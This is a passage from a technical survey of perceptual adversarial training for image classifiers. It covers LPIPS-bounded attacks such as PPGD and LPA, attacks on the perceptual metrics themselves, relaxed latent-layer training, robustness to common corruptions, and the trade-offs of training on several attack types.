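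AlexNet-based LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that workers called different. Even a network with random weights tracked their answers better than L2 distance did. But the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that LPIPS predicts which individual images people will find altered.

### Two searches inside the bound

PGD's step and projection, both simple in an Lp ball, become difficult with LPIPS because the distance itself comes from a neural network.

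The first attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), approximates the network by a linear function at each step. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ, which describes how the activations respond to small pixel changes. A small change δ then moves the image an LPIPS distance of about ‖Jδ‖₂. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of size η solves

max over δ of gᵀδ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η.

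The solution is δ = ηv / ‖Jv‖₂, where v = (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels that affect the loss equally, but changing the first increases the LPIPS distance four times as much as changing the second by the same amount. The formula changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first. This raises the loss about twice as much as a plain gradient step of the same LPIPS size.

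For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, which makes it too large to compute and invert. PPGD instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates v from products of JᵀJ with vectors. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and five iterations are enough in practice. If the image ends up outside the bound, PPGD moves it back along the gradient of the distance, usually in two or three steps.

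The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), uses an adjustable penalty of the kind described earlier and maximizes

L(f(x′), y) − λ max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε).

L is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so a positive value means an error. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient steps, multiplying λ by ten whenever a round ends outside the bound. A final projection corrects any remaining violation.

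### A cheaper search for training

PAT uses the min-max formula from the first section, with the LPIPS set as S(x). In testing, LPA runs five rounds of 40 steps, which would be too slow for training. PAT therefore uses Fast-LPA, which runs a single round of ten steps while λ rises from 1 to 10. It also omits the final projection, so some of its images fall outside the bound.

A ten-step Fast-LPA search needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for ten-step PGD. PAT attacks only the images that the classifier labels correctly, which saves time and raises clean accuracy. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) later at least halved PAT's training time by training on selected subsets of the data, with competitive accuracy.

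Externally bounded PAT computes LPIPS from the activations of a separate, fixed network, here AlexNet. Self-bounded PAT uses the activations of the classifier being trained, which saves computation but changes the perturbation set after every update. In principle, the classifier could shrink this set by reacting more strongly to small pixel changes, but training does not directly reward this because each update treats the attacked images as fixed.

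For the main tests, Laidlaw and colleagues always measured LPIPS with AlexNet, so every classifier faced the same bound.

### Accuracy under attacks left out of training

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on the five attacks from the human study that LPIPS does not bound. For CIFAR-10, they omitted the JPEG attack. Their main measure is union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every one of these attacks. The last two columns show accuracy under the perceptual attacks, at an AlexNet bound of 0.5.

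| Training | Dataset | Clean | Union | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ImageNet-100 | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | ImageNet-100 | 81.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | ImageNet-100 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | ImageNet-100 | 72.6% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | ImageNet-100 | 75.7% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
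| L∞ noise | CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Worst of all four attacks | CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 21.9% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 26.6% | 9.8% |

PAT more than doubled the union accuracy of L2 training on ImageNet-100. The AlexNet version also had slightly higher clean accuracy than L2 training, so a trade of clean accuracy for robustness does not explain its gain. But compared with ordinary training, PAT lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 17 points on ImageNet-100 and by 12 to 23 points on CIFAR-10.

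The self-bounded network also was not very weak against any of the five attacks on ImageNet-100. Its lowest score was 37.7%, under L2 noise, while the L2-trained network scored 22.8% under stAdv.

On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT slightly exceeded the union accuracy of a network trained on the worst of the four test attacks, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. It trained on none of those attacks and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version gained another six points of union accuracy but lost almost eleven points of clean accuracy.

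Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by noting that warps, recolorings and pixel noise have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances when people notice them about equally often. A moderate LPIPS bound can therefore cover changes that would require a huge Lp ball.

### The effective size of the set

Much of PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on small differences in how far the training attack reaches.

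| LPIPS network | Projection in training | Bound | Clean | Union | stAdv | L∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | No | 0.5 | 82.4% | 21.9% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| Self | Yes | 0.5 | 83.9% | 5.8% | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Self | No | 0.4 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 10.3% | 31.1% |
| AlexNet | No | 0.7 | 80.0% | 16.7% | 33.2% | 35.5% |
| AlexNet | No | 1.0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 64.5% | 28.7% |

Adding a projection to Fast-LPA, so that every training image obeys the bound, lowered union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. Reducing the bound to 0.4 without projection had about the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that leaving out the projection increases the effective bound. The drop in union accuracy came mainly from warps, while accuracy under L∞ noise rose slightly. Most of the self-bounded network's union accuracy therefore comes from training on images outside the nominal bound of 0.5.

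The test attacks also go beyond the nominal sets. On CIFAR-10, their average LPIPS distance was 1.13 measured with AlexNet, against a training bound of 1.0, and 0.88 measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, against a training bound of 0.5. PAT's success against these attacks therefore comes partly from generalizing beyond the perturbation sets used in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues cite this difference between the two averages as their reason for using a lower bound in self-bounded PAT. They therefore chose the set's size with some knowledge of the test attacks, though they did not train on them. A developer preparing for unknown attacks would not have this information, and the table suggests that a slightly smaller bound could remove most of the benefit.

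### Failure inside the perceptual bound

PAT networks are not robust to perceptual attacks. LPA reduced the self-bounded ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. At a bound of 0.5, it reduced the AlexNet-bounded CIFAR-10 network to 9.8%, even though that network was trained at a bound of 1.0. Workers in the human study called 27% of LPA's images different at a bound of 0.5, so most of these alterations were hard to see.

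The self-bounded network did better when its own activations defined the bound. Its accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 39.6% under the strongest variant of LPA, with the bound lowered to 0.25 because ResNet-50 distances tend to be about half as large as AlexNet's. A network can thus become fairly robust to attacks bounded by its own measure of distance and still fail against attacks bounded by another network's.

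As with rotations, accuracy under attack depends heavily on the search method. With AlexNet as the measure of perceptual distance, the self-bounded ImageNet-100 network had 45.2% accuracy against PPGD with one projection method and 28.7% with another.

A later attack, PWCF, did better still. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, adapting a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Every pixel value in an image has its own limit, and such a large number of constraints slows the solver down. PWCF can combine a group of constraints into one by taking the L2 norm of all the violations, which is zero only if every constraint holds. It also caps the loss just above the point where the classifier errs, since a larger error gains nothing, so that further optimization can go towards meeting the bound.

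They tested an AlexNet-bounded PAT network on ImageNet-100 at a bound of 0.5. An attack counted as successful only if its image stayed within the bound.

| Attack, using the margin between classes as the loss | Successful attacks | Images outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| PWCF | 100% | 0.0% |

Fast-LPA, the attack that PAT trains on, missed many harmful images inside the bound and often produced images outside it. It did much worse with cross-entropy as the loss, when 3.5% of its attacks succeeded and 73.8% of its images fell outside the bound. A stronger search during training might therefore help, but the set may also be too large for a ResNet-50 to handle. These experiments do not separate the two explanations.

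A better search would take longer. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), PWCF took about ten times as long as a strong version of PGD on Lp attacks. The paper recommends PWCF for testing rather than training.

PAT's robustness to ordinary pixel noise held up well when retested. Laidlaw and colleagues reported 41.0% accuracy under L2 noise and 46.8% under L∞ noise for their AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 network. Liang and colleagues tested such a network with PWCF combined with the strong version of PGD and measured 40.9% and 45.2%.

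### Fooling the distance itself

A neural network that measures distance is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. It can assign a large distance to an invisible change, which excludes that change from the perturbation set used in training. It can also assign a small distance to a drastic change, and the set may then include images whose label is no longer correct.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first kind of error. They searched for pixel noise with an L∞ size of at most 0.05 that changed AlexNet's activations as much as possible. This noise moved nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images more than 0.5 in LPIPS distance, beyond PAT's usual test bound. They call the noise nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, and workers in the earlier study noticed 39% of L∞ perturbations of size 8/255. Some of the large distances may therefore have been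 justified.

Much smaller changes can also cause errors in LPIPS. Researchers often test a perceptual distance by showing people a reference image and two variations, asking which variation is closer to the reference, and checking whether the distance ranks them the same way. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), a one-pixel attack reversed how AlexNet-based LPIPS ranked the two variations in 82% of the samples.

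The second kind of error occurs in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a plain gray image and adjusted it until CLIP's final output was as close as possible to its output for a real photograph. The result looked like noise. A perturbation set based on this distance would contain meaningless images that the classifier had to label as the photographed object. LPIPS is probably less prone to this error because it also compares early layers, which keep more of the image's detail.

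### Attempts at a sturdier distance

R-LPIPS, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, restores the weights that Laidlaw and colleagues left out and trains them adversarially while keeping AlexNet fixed. This made the metric modestly more robust on BAPPS, a collection of human judgments about small distorted image patches. For distortions produced by neural networks, L∞ noise of 8/255 lowered agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

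They also used R-LPIPS to attack PAT networks on CIFAR-10. With a bound of 0.5, PPGD reduced the AlexNet-bounded network's accuracy to 26.6% when the bound was on LPIPS and 4.3% when it was on R-LPIPS. LPA reduced it to 9.8% and 0.2% respectively. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same adversarial noise, so the same bound may allow larger changes. The paper shows sample images in which the changes are hard to see but reports no human study, so the attacks bounded by LPIPS and R-LPIPS may not be equally noticeable.

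Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, aimed for a guarantee. They trained a network f whose output can never move farther than its input, a property called 1-Lipschitz. If all outputs also have length 1, a pixel change δ alters the distance d between two images by at most its own L2 length:

|d(x₁, x₂) − d(x₁ + δ, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The LipSim network learned to imitate DreamSim, a more accurate distance built from three large vision models. On NIGHTS, a newer collection of human judgments, adversarial image changes with an L2 norm of 2 cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 0.9%. LipSim's agreement fell only from 85.6% to 72.2%.

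The proven figures are much lower. A version of LipSim trained for larger margins had certified agreement of 66.4% for changes up to an L2 size of 0.14 and 23.5% for changes up to 0.42. Laidlaw and colleagues used an L2 attack of size 4.7 on ImageNet-100, about eleven times 0.42.

Croce and colleagues got better results by starting from larger models. They took CLIP's image encoder and continued training it on ImageNet images with L∞ noise of 4/255. One of their two methods trains the encoder φ to keep its output for a noisy image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one, by minimizing

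max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂².

The other uses class labels and gave the more robust distance, shown in the table as robust CLIP. The entries measure agreement with human judgments before and after adding L∞ noise of 4/255 to the reference image. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
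| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Adversarial training usually lowers clean performance, but here it raised CLIP's agreement with people on both collections. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean little to people. When they repeated the gray-image experiment with a robust encoder, they got a recognizable version of the photograph.

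The BAPPS columns are probably more relevant to PAT. BAPPS covers distortions of a single image patch, which is closer to what a perturbation set must measure than the differences in pose, object shape and number of items that NIGHTS covers. Even robust CLIP scores far below chance on BAPPS under attack. These repairs also define an attack on the distance as a small Lp change, although the perceptual distance was meant to cover perturbations outside Lp balls.

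None of these three papers reports training a classifier against perturbations bounded by its new distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues name PAT with R-LPIPS as future work, and Croce and colleagues apply their distances to image retrieval and to filtering unsafe images.

### Broader tests and other approaches

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack, including attacks bounded by LPIPS, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over earlier work, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. This test is harsher than the union accuracy above, which uses only one strength per attack.

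Several groups have tried to match PAT's robustness to many kinds of attack with simpler methods. Kireev and colleagues directly perturb the activations at several layers, a relaxation of LPIPS training that takes less compute. On CIFAR-10, their network was more robust to LPIPS-bounded attacks than an L2-trained network or one trained with a fast version of PAT, even though they had chosen all the settings for accuracy on common corruptions.

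*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) keeps the L2 ball and adds a regularization term to the loss. Union accuracy over L2 noise, L∞ noise, stAdv and recoloring rose from 1.2% to 31.3%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points and training took about a third longer. The attacks seem milder than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, since plain L2 training kept 69.7% accuracy under L2 noise in this paper and 47.8% in theirs, so the result does not show that this method outperforms PAT. It suggests that a network can gain much of this robustness across attacks without a perceptual distance.

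Even a perfect perceptual distance would not depend on the classifier's task, so a color change would count the same for the tomato sorter mentioned earlier as for a classifier that only names objects. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a measure called Projected Displacement, which uses labeled training data to estimate which changes lead toward another class. The same amount of change can then count as safe in one direction and unsafe in another. The paper leaves effective ways of training against this measure to future work.

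## How perceptual training performs on common corruptions

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PAT on common corruptions, using CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, a 100-class subset of ImageNet-C. PAT got the best overall scores, but the measure they used hides a large loss of accuracy.

### Relative corruption error

Laidlaw and colleagues report relative corruption error, a second measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed with their benchmark. For one corruption type c it is

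R_c = (E_c − E₀) / (A_c − A₀).

E_c is the classifier's error on that corruption, averaged over the five levels, and E₀ is its error on clean images. A_c and A₀ are the same two errors for AlexNet. A score of 1 means the corruption raises the classifier's error by as many points as it raises AlexNet's, and lower scores are better.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, all types | CIFAR-10-C, weather | ImageNet-100-C, all types | ImageNet-100-C, weather |
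|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| L∞ noise | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| L2 noise | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

PAT has the lowest overall score on both datasets, though on ImageNet-100-C weather it does worse than ordinary training.

Subtracting the clean error favors inaccurate classifiers, because an image that a classifier gets wrong both when clean and in fog adds nothing to the score. Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to every image gets a perfect score of 0.

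This matters here because PAT lowers clean accuracy a great deal. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) gives the plain errors of the same CIFAR-10 networks, which Laidlaw and colleagues supplied.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 74.2% | 20.60 |
| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 79.3% | 7.51 |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 78.2% | 6.83 |
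| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 76.5% | 5.94 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 65.8% | 5.85 |

Ranking the networks by their drops gives the same order as ranking them by relative score, but ranking them by accuracy gives a very different one. L∞ training has the highest accuracy, and AlexNet-bounded PAT is more than eight points less accurate than no defense. On the four weather corruptions, self-bounded PAT has an average error of about 25%, compared with 15% for ordinary training, even though its relative score for weather is better.

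The same problem affects most comparisons between robust and ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that adversarially trained ImageNet models had clean accuracy 8.5 to 20 points lower than ordinary models of the same architecture.

On ImageNet-100-C, Kireev and colleagues measured 45.2% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained with PAT and 47.5% for a smaller ResNet-18 trained normally. The difference in size should, if anything, favor PAT. The PAT network was more accurate at the highest corruption severity, with 29.1% against 25.4%.

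### A small ball, well tuned

Several earlier papers had concluded that Lp adversarial training does not help with common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues noticed that these papers used existing robust networks, whose training radii had been chosen to resist attacks, and instead trained a ResNet-18 at many radii.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% without adversarial training. Adversarial training with an L2 ball gave 83.4% at a radius of 0.1, 79.4% at the standard 0.5, and 73.7% at 1. The L∞ results follow the same pattern, with 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at the standard 8/255. The larger radii reduce clean accuracy too much. *RAMP* (2024) reports 77.2% for L2 training and 73.4% for L∞ training at the standard radii with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. Kireev and colleagues reached 85.5% and 84.8% with that architecture after tuning.

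A radius of 0.1 is much smaller than the L2 distance by which most of the corruptions move a CIFAR-10 image, which is between 1 and 13. Ford and colleagues' geometric argument explains how such a small ball can protect against distant random noise, and most of the gain is on noise. In averages of the published scores, L2 training raised accuracy from 52.9% to 81.6% on the three noise corruptions and from 80.1% to 83.8% on the other twelve.

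On ImageNet-100-C, tuned L2 training gained only 0.9 points, from 47.5% to 48.4%. It lost 0.8 points at the mildest corruption level and gained 2.5 at the most severe.

An even simpler method, adding Gaussian noise to every training image, reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adding noise to only half of each batch reached 85.0%, better than L2 training. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nearly always has a length close to 2.77, so a network trained only on noisy images sees a thin shell around each image and nothing inside it. Its loss was lowest near that noise level and rose when the noise was weaker or stronger. Including clean images in each batch largely fixes this. Adversarial training did not have the problem because its search covers the whole ball.

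Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and closely resembles two others, so Gaussian training's 85.0% is not a fair measure of accuracy on unseen corruptions. On the twelve corruptions that are not noise, Gaussian training averages 83.9%, almost exactly the same as L2 training.

### Perturbing the layers instead of the image

L2 training did slightly better than L∞ training, which suggested to Kireev and colleagues that a distance closer to human perception might do better still. PAT was too slow for the many training runs that tuning requires, so they derived a faster method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT).

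Suppose first that the perceptual distance compares only one layer. Let φ(x) be the activations at that layer and h the rest of the network, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)). The perceptual search is

max over δ of L(h(φ(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

Now write r for the change in the activations. The same problem becomes

max over δ and r of L(h(φ(x) + r), y), subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε and r = φ(x + δ) − φ(x).

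The second condition requires that some actual image produce the change r, and it is what makes the search slow. Kireev and colleagues drop it:

max over r of L(h(φ(x) + r), y), subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε.

This is a relaxation because every r that satisfied both conditions still satisfies the remaining one. The maximum can only stay the same or rise, so if a network's loss is low on the relaxed problem, it is also low on every image within the perceptual bound. The search can now reach activations that no image could produce, such as changing an activation from 0.2 to −0.3 in a layer whose outputs are never negative. But r lies in an ordinary L2 ball, so projection only requires rescaling.

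With several layers, the perceptual bound limits a weighted sum of squared changes, Σ αₗ‖rₗ‖² ≤ ε². RLAT replaces this with a separate limit for each layer, ‖rₗ‖ ≤ ε/√αₗ. The bound on the sum implies each of these limits, so this step is a relaxation too. If six layers all reach their limits, the sum is 6ε², as though ε were about 2.4 times larger.

Training then needs only one gradient step per image:

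1. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss at the input, the first convolution and four later layers.
2. Scale each gradient to the length allowed at its layer.
3. Run the image again, adding each perturbation at its layer, and update the weights.

The method Kireev and colleagues run is looser than the derivation. They set each layer's limit by a rule of thumb, larger for layers with more values and smaller for deeper layers. They also perturb the raw activations, whereas LPIPS first scales them to length 1. A single step may fall short of the maximum, so the guarantee about images within the bound does not hold in practice.

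On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 0.8 hours, Lp training 1.3 hours, RLAT 1.8 hours and PAT 9.4 hours. On ImageNet-100, RLAT took 6.2 hours on one GPU.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) also perturbs a hidden layer, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This balanced clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 held-out attacks better than pixel-based adversarial training did. The paper did not test random corruptions.

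### What the perceptual bound adds

Kireev and colleagues tuned each method before comparing them, except that they used the existing PAT network on ImageNet-100. AugMix also has a version with a consistency penalty, much like the one Yang and colleagues used for rotations.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
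| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| L∞ noise | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 noise | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| PAT | 93.4% | 80.6% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 94.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
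| The same with RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

PAT did worse on CIFAR-10-C than tuned L2 training, even with a much smaller bound than Laidlaw and colleagues used. The paper's breakdown by severity averages 82.4% for PAT, not 80.6%, but that is still a percentage point below L2.

RLAT beat L2 training by 0.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 on ImageNet-100-C. With WideResNet-28-10, it led on CIFAR-10-C by 0.4. Three RLAT runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the 0.7-point gain is probably real, but it comes almost entirely from the three noise corruptions. RLAT averages 84.8% on those, three points more than L2 training, and 84.0% on the other twelve, where L2 training averages 83.8%.

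RLAT also improved every augmentation method that Kireev and colleagues combined it with. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a randomly altered neural network, and adding RLAT raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.3% to 87.8%. Gains on ImageNet-100-C ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points. But most of this benefit does not require a perceptual distance. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with plain L2 training scored 88.3%, within 0.2 points of the RLAT version. With the consistency penalty, it scored 89.0%, within 0.6 points of the RLAT version.

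The training recipe can matter more than the distance. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reached 87.2% on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18 and an L∞ ball of 2/255, three points above RLAT. It also changed the loss function, the learning-rate schedule and the data augmentation, and any of these could account for the gain.

Adversarial training also improved calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the average mismatch was 16.6 points for the ordinary network, 10.5 after L2 training and 9.9 after RLAT. Here too, L2 training alone gave most of the improvement.

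### Fog and contrast

The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10-C from Kireev and colleagues. All the simple methods lowered accuracy on two corruptions. The gradient penalty in the second row discourages rapid changes in the loss as the pixels change.

| Training | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 83.1% | 68.1% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 78.7% | 66.3% |
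| L2 noise, radius 0.1 | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| L2 noise, radius 0.5 | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| RLAT | 76.7% | 62.6% |

Even a radius of 0.01 lowered both scores. A likely reason is that these corruptions shrink the differences between pixels to the size of the changes that the network is trained to ignore. Suppose two adjacent areas differ by 0.4, and heavy fog cuts contrast to a tenth. The areas now differ by 0.04, so an adversary could erase the edge between them by moving each side by 0.02, well within the standard L∞ radius of 0.031. A network trained at that radius has learned not to rely on such an edge.

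RLAT did slightly worse than L2 training on both fog and contrast, even though LPIPS seems better suited than L2 distance to measuring these corruptions. By L2 distance, the strongest brightness change is larger than the strongest fog or contrast change, despite doing far less harm. LPIPS orders the three more sensibly, at 0.13 for brightness, 0.33 for fog and 0.39 for contrast. Laidlaw and colleagues' self-bounded PAT network, with its wider bound, scored 61.2% on contrast, which was better than their L2-trained network (52.9%) but well below their ordinary network (84.0%).

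Worst-case training can raise accuracy on fog and contrast rather than lower it. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* proposes AdA, which passes each image through an image-to-image network and searches for small changes to that network's weights that raise the classifier's loss. With EDSR as the network, AdA raised accuracy from 83.0% to 88.2% on fog and from 71.4% to 85.1% on contrast. L2 training at a radius of 0.5, run in the same code, lowered accuracy to 66.1% on fog and 55.2% on contrast.

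Over all 15 corruptions, AdA with EDSR raised accuracy from 70.6% to 84.5%. Random weight changes without the search reached only 71.7%, so most of the gain came from the search. The choice of network mattered just as much, since two of the four image-to-image networks barely improved average accuracy and made accuracy on fog much worse. AdA added only 0.2 points to the accuracy of AugMix and DeepAugment combined, bringing it to 92.2%.

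### Vision transformers

Kireev and colleagues used convolutional networks. More recent measurements on vision transformers cover large Lp balls and random noise, but not perceptual bounds.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* adversarially fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B with L∞ perturbations of radius 8/255. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 68.5% to 52.9% on CIFAR-100-C, and from 51.8% to 28.0% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. The paper also reports how much of its clean accuracy each network loses to corruption. This drop shrank from 20.4% to 17.6% on CIFAR-100-C, which makes adversarial training appear to help, even though accuracy on the corrupted images fell by almost 16 points. The radius was eight times the best one for a ResNet-18, so a smaller radius might still help a transformer.

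In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), "adversarial" training means training on random Gaussian noise or blur. Fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 such images improved performance on the corruption used in training and had no effect on the other. Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18, which was trained on noise from the start, gained almost four points on the twelve corruptions that are not noise. The transformer was trained on far fewer noisy images, so the difference may come from the amount of training rather than the architecture.

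## Whether robustness to one family carries over to another

Training on small L2 perturbations raised average accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions, although it lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. So some robustness carries over between families, at least for random corruptions. Held-out attacks are a harder test because an adversary picks the most harmful perturbation in the new family.

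### Training on a single attack

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of four attacks and tested every network on all four. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies.

| Training attack | L∞ noise | L2 noise | stAdv warps | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| L∞ noise | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| L2 noise | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| stAdv warps | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
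| ReColorAdv | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

Training on noise gave about 54% accuracy under recoloring, only 11 points less than training on recoloring, but the recoloring-trained network scored below 10% on noise. A likely reason is that an Lp ball contains small changes in every direction, including small recolorings, while a recoloring set contains very little of the ball. No network trained on another attack reached 8% accuracy on warps, and training on warps gave almost no robustness to the other attacks.

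Results on ImageNet-100 were similar. Networks trained on warps or recolorings scored at most 3.7% on any other attack, while the L2-trained network scored 56.6% under an attack on JPEG coefficients, 31.2% under recoloring and 22.8% under warps.

On CIFAR-10, PAT did better against two held-out attacks than networks trained on those attacks. PAT with AlexNet scored 64.5% on warps, compared with 53.9% for the network trained on warps, and self-bounded PAT scored 71.0% on recoloring, compared with 65.0% for the network trained on recoloring. But networks trained on these attacks at twice the bound did better than PAT, as the earlier tables show, so PAT's advantage may come from the size of its perturbation set.

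### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every attack the developer can list. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) run all the attacks on each training image and use one of two strategies. The average strategy trains on all the resulting adversarial examples, and the maximum strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. The maximum strategy is ordinary adversarial training with the union of the sets as S(x). Both strategies require computation in proportion to the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random for each training step takes less computation.

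Laidlaw and colleagues tested all three against the four attacks above. For each column, the last row gives the best result achieved by any network in the previous table.

| Strategy | L∞ noise | L2 noise | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Maximum | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
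| Best single-attack network | 49.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 65.0% | 4.0% |

Training here includes every family, yet the best union accuracy is 21.4%. A network that matched every specialist could have reached 47.8%. Adding recoloring barely lowers accuracy, but robustness to warps trades off against robustness to noise. The maximum strategy does twice as well on warps as the average strategy but much worse on noise.

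Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ usually equals the label, and each of d weak features is Gaussian with a small mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak features has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

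An L∞ attack of size 0.06 hardly changes x₀ but moves the mean of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that relies on those features fails. An L1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes, hardly changes the sum of the weak features, but an attack of size 2 can flip x₀ and defeat a classifier that relies on it. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

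A similar argument applies to rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift of up to three pixels each way can move x₀ to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak features. A classifier can ignore those positions, but then it depends on features that small noise reverses.

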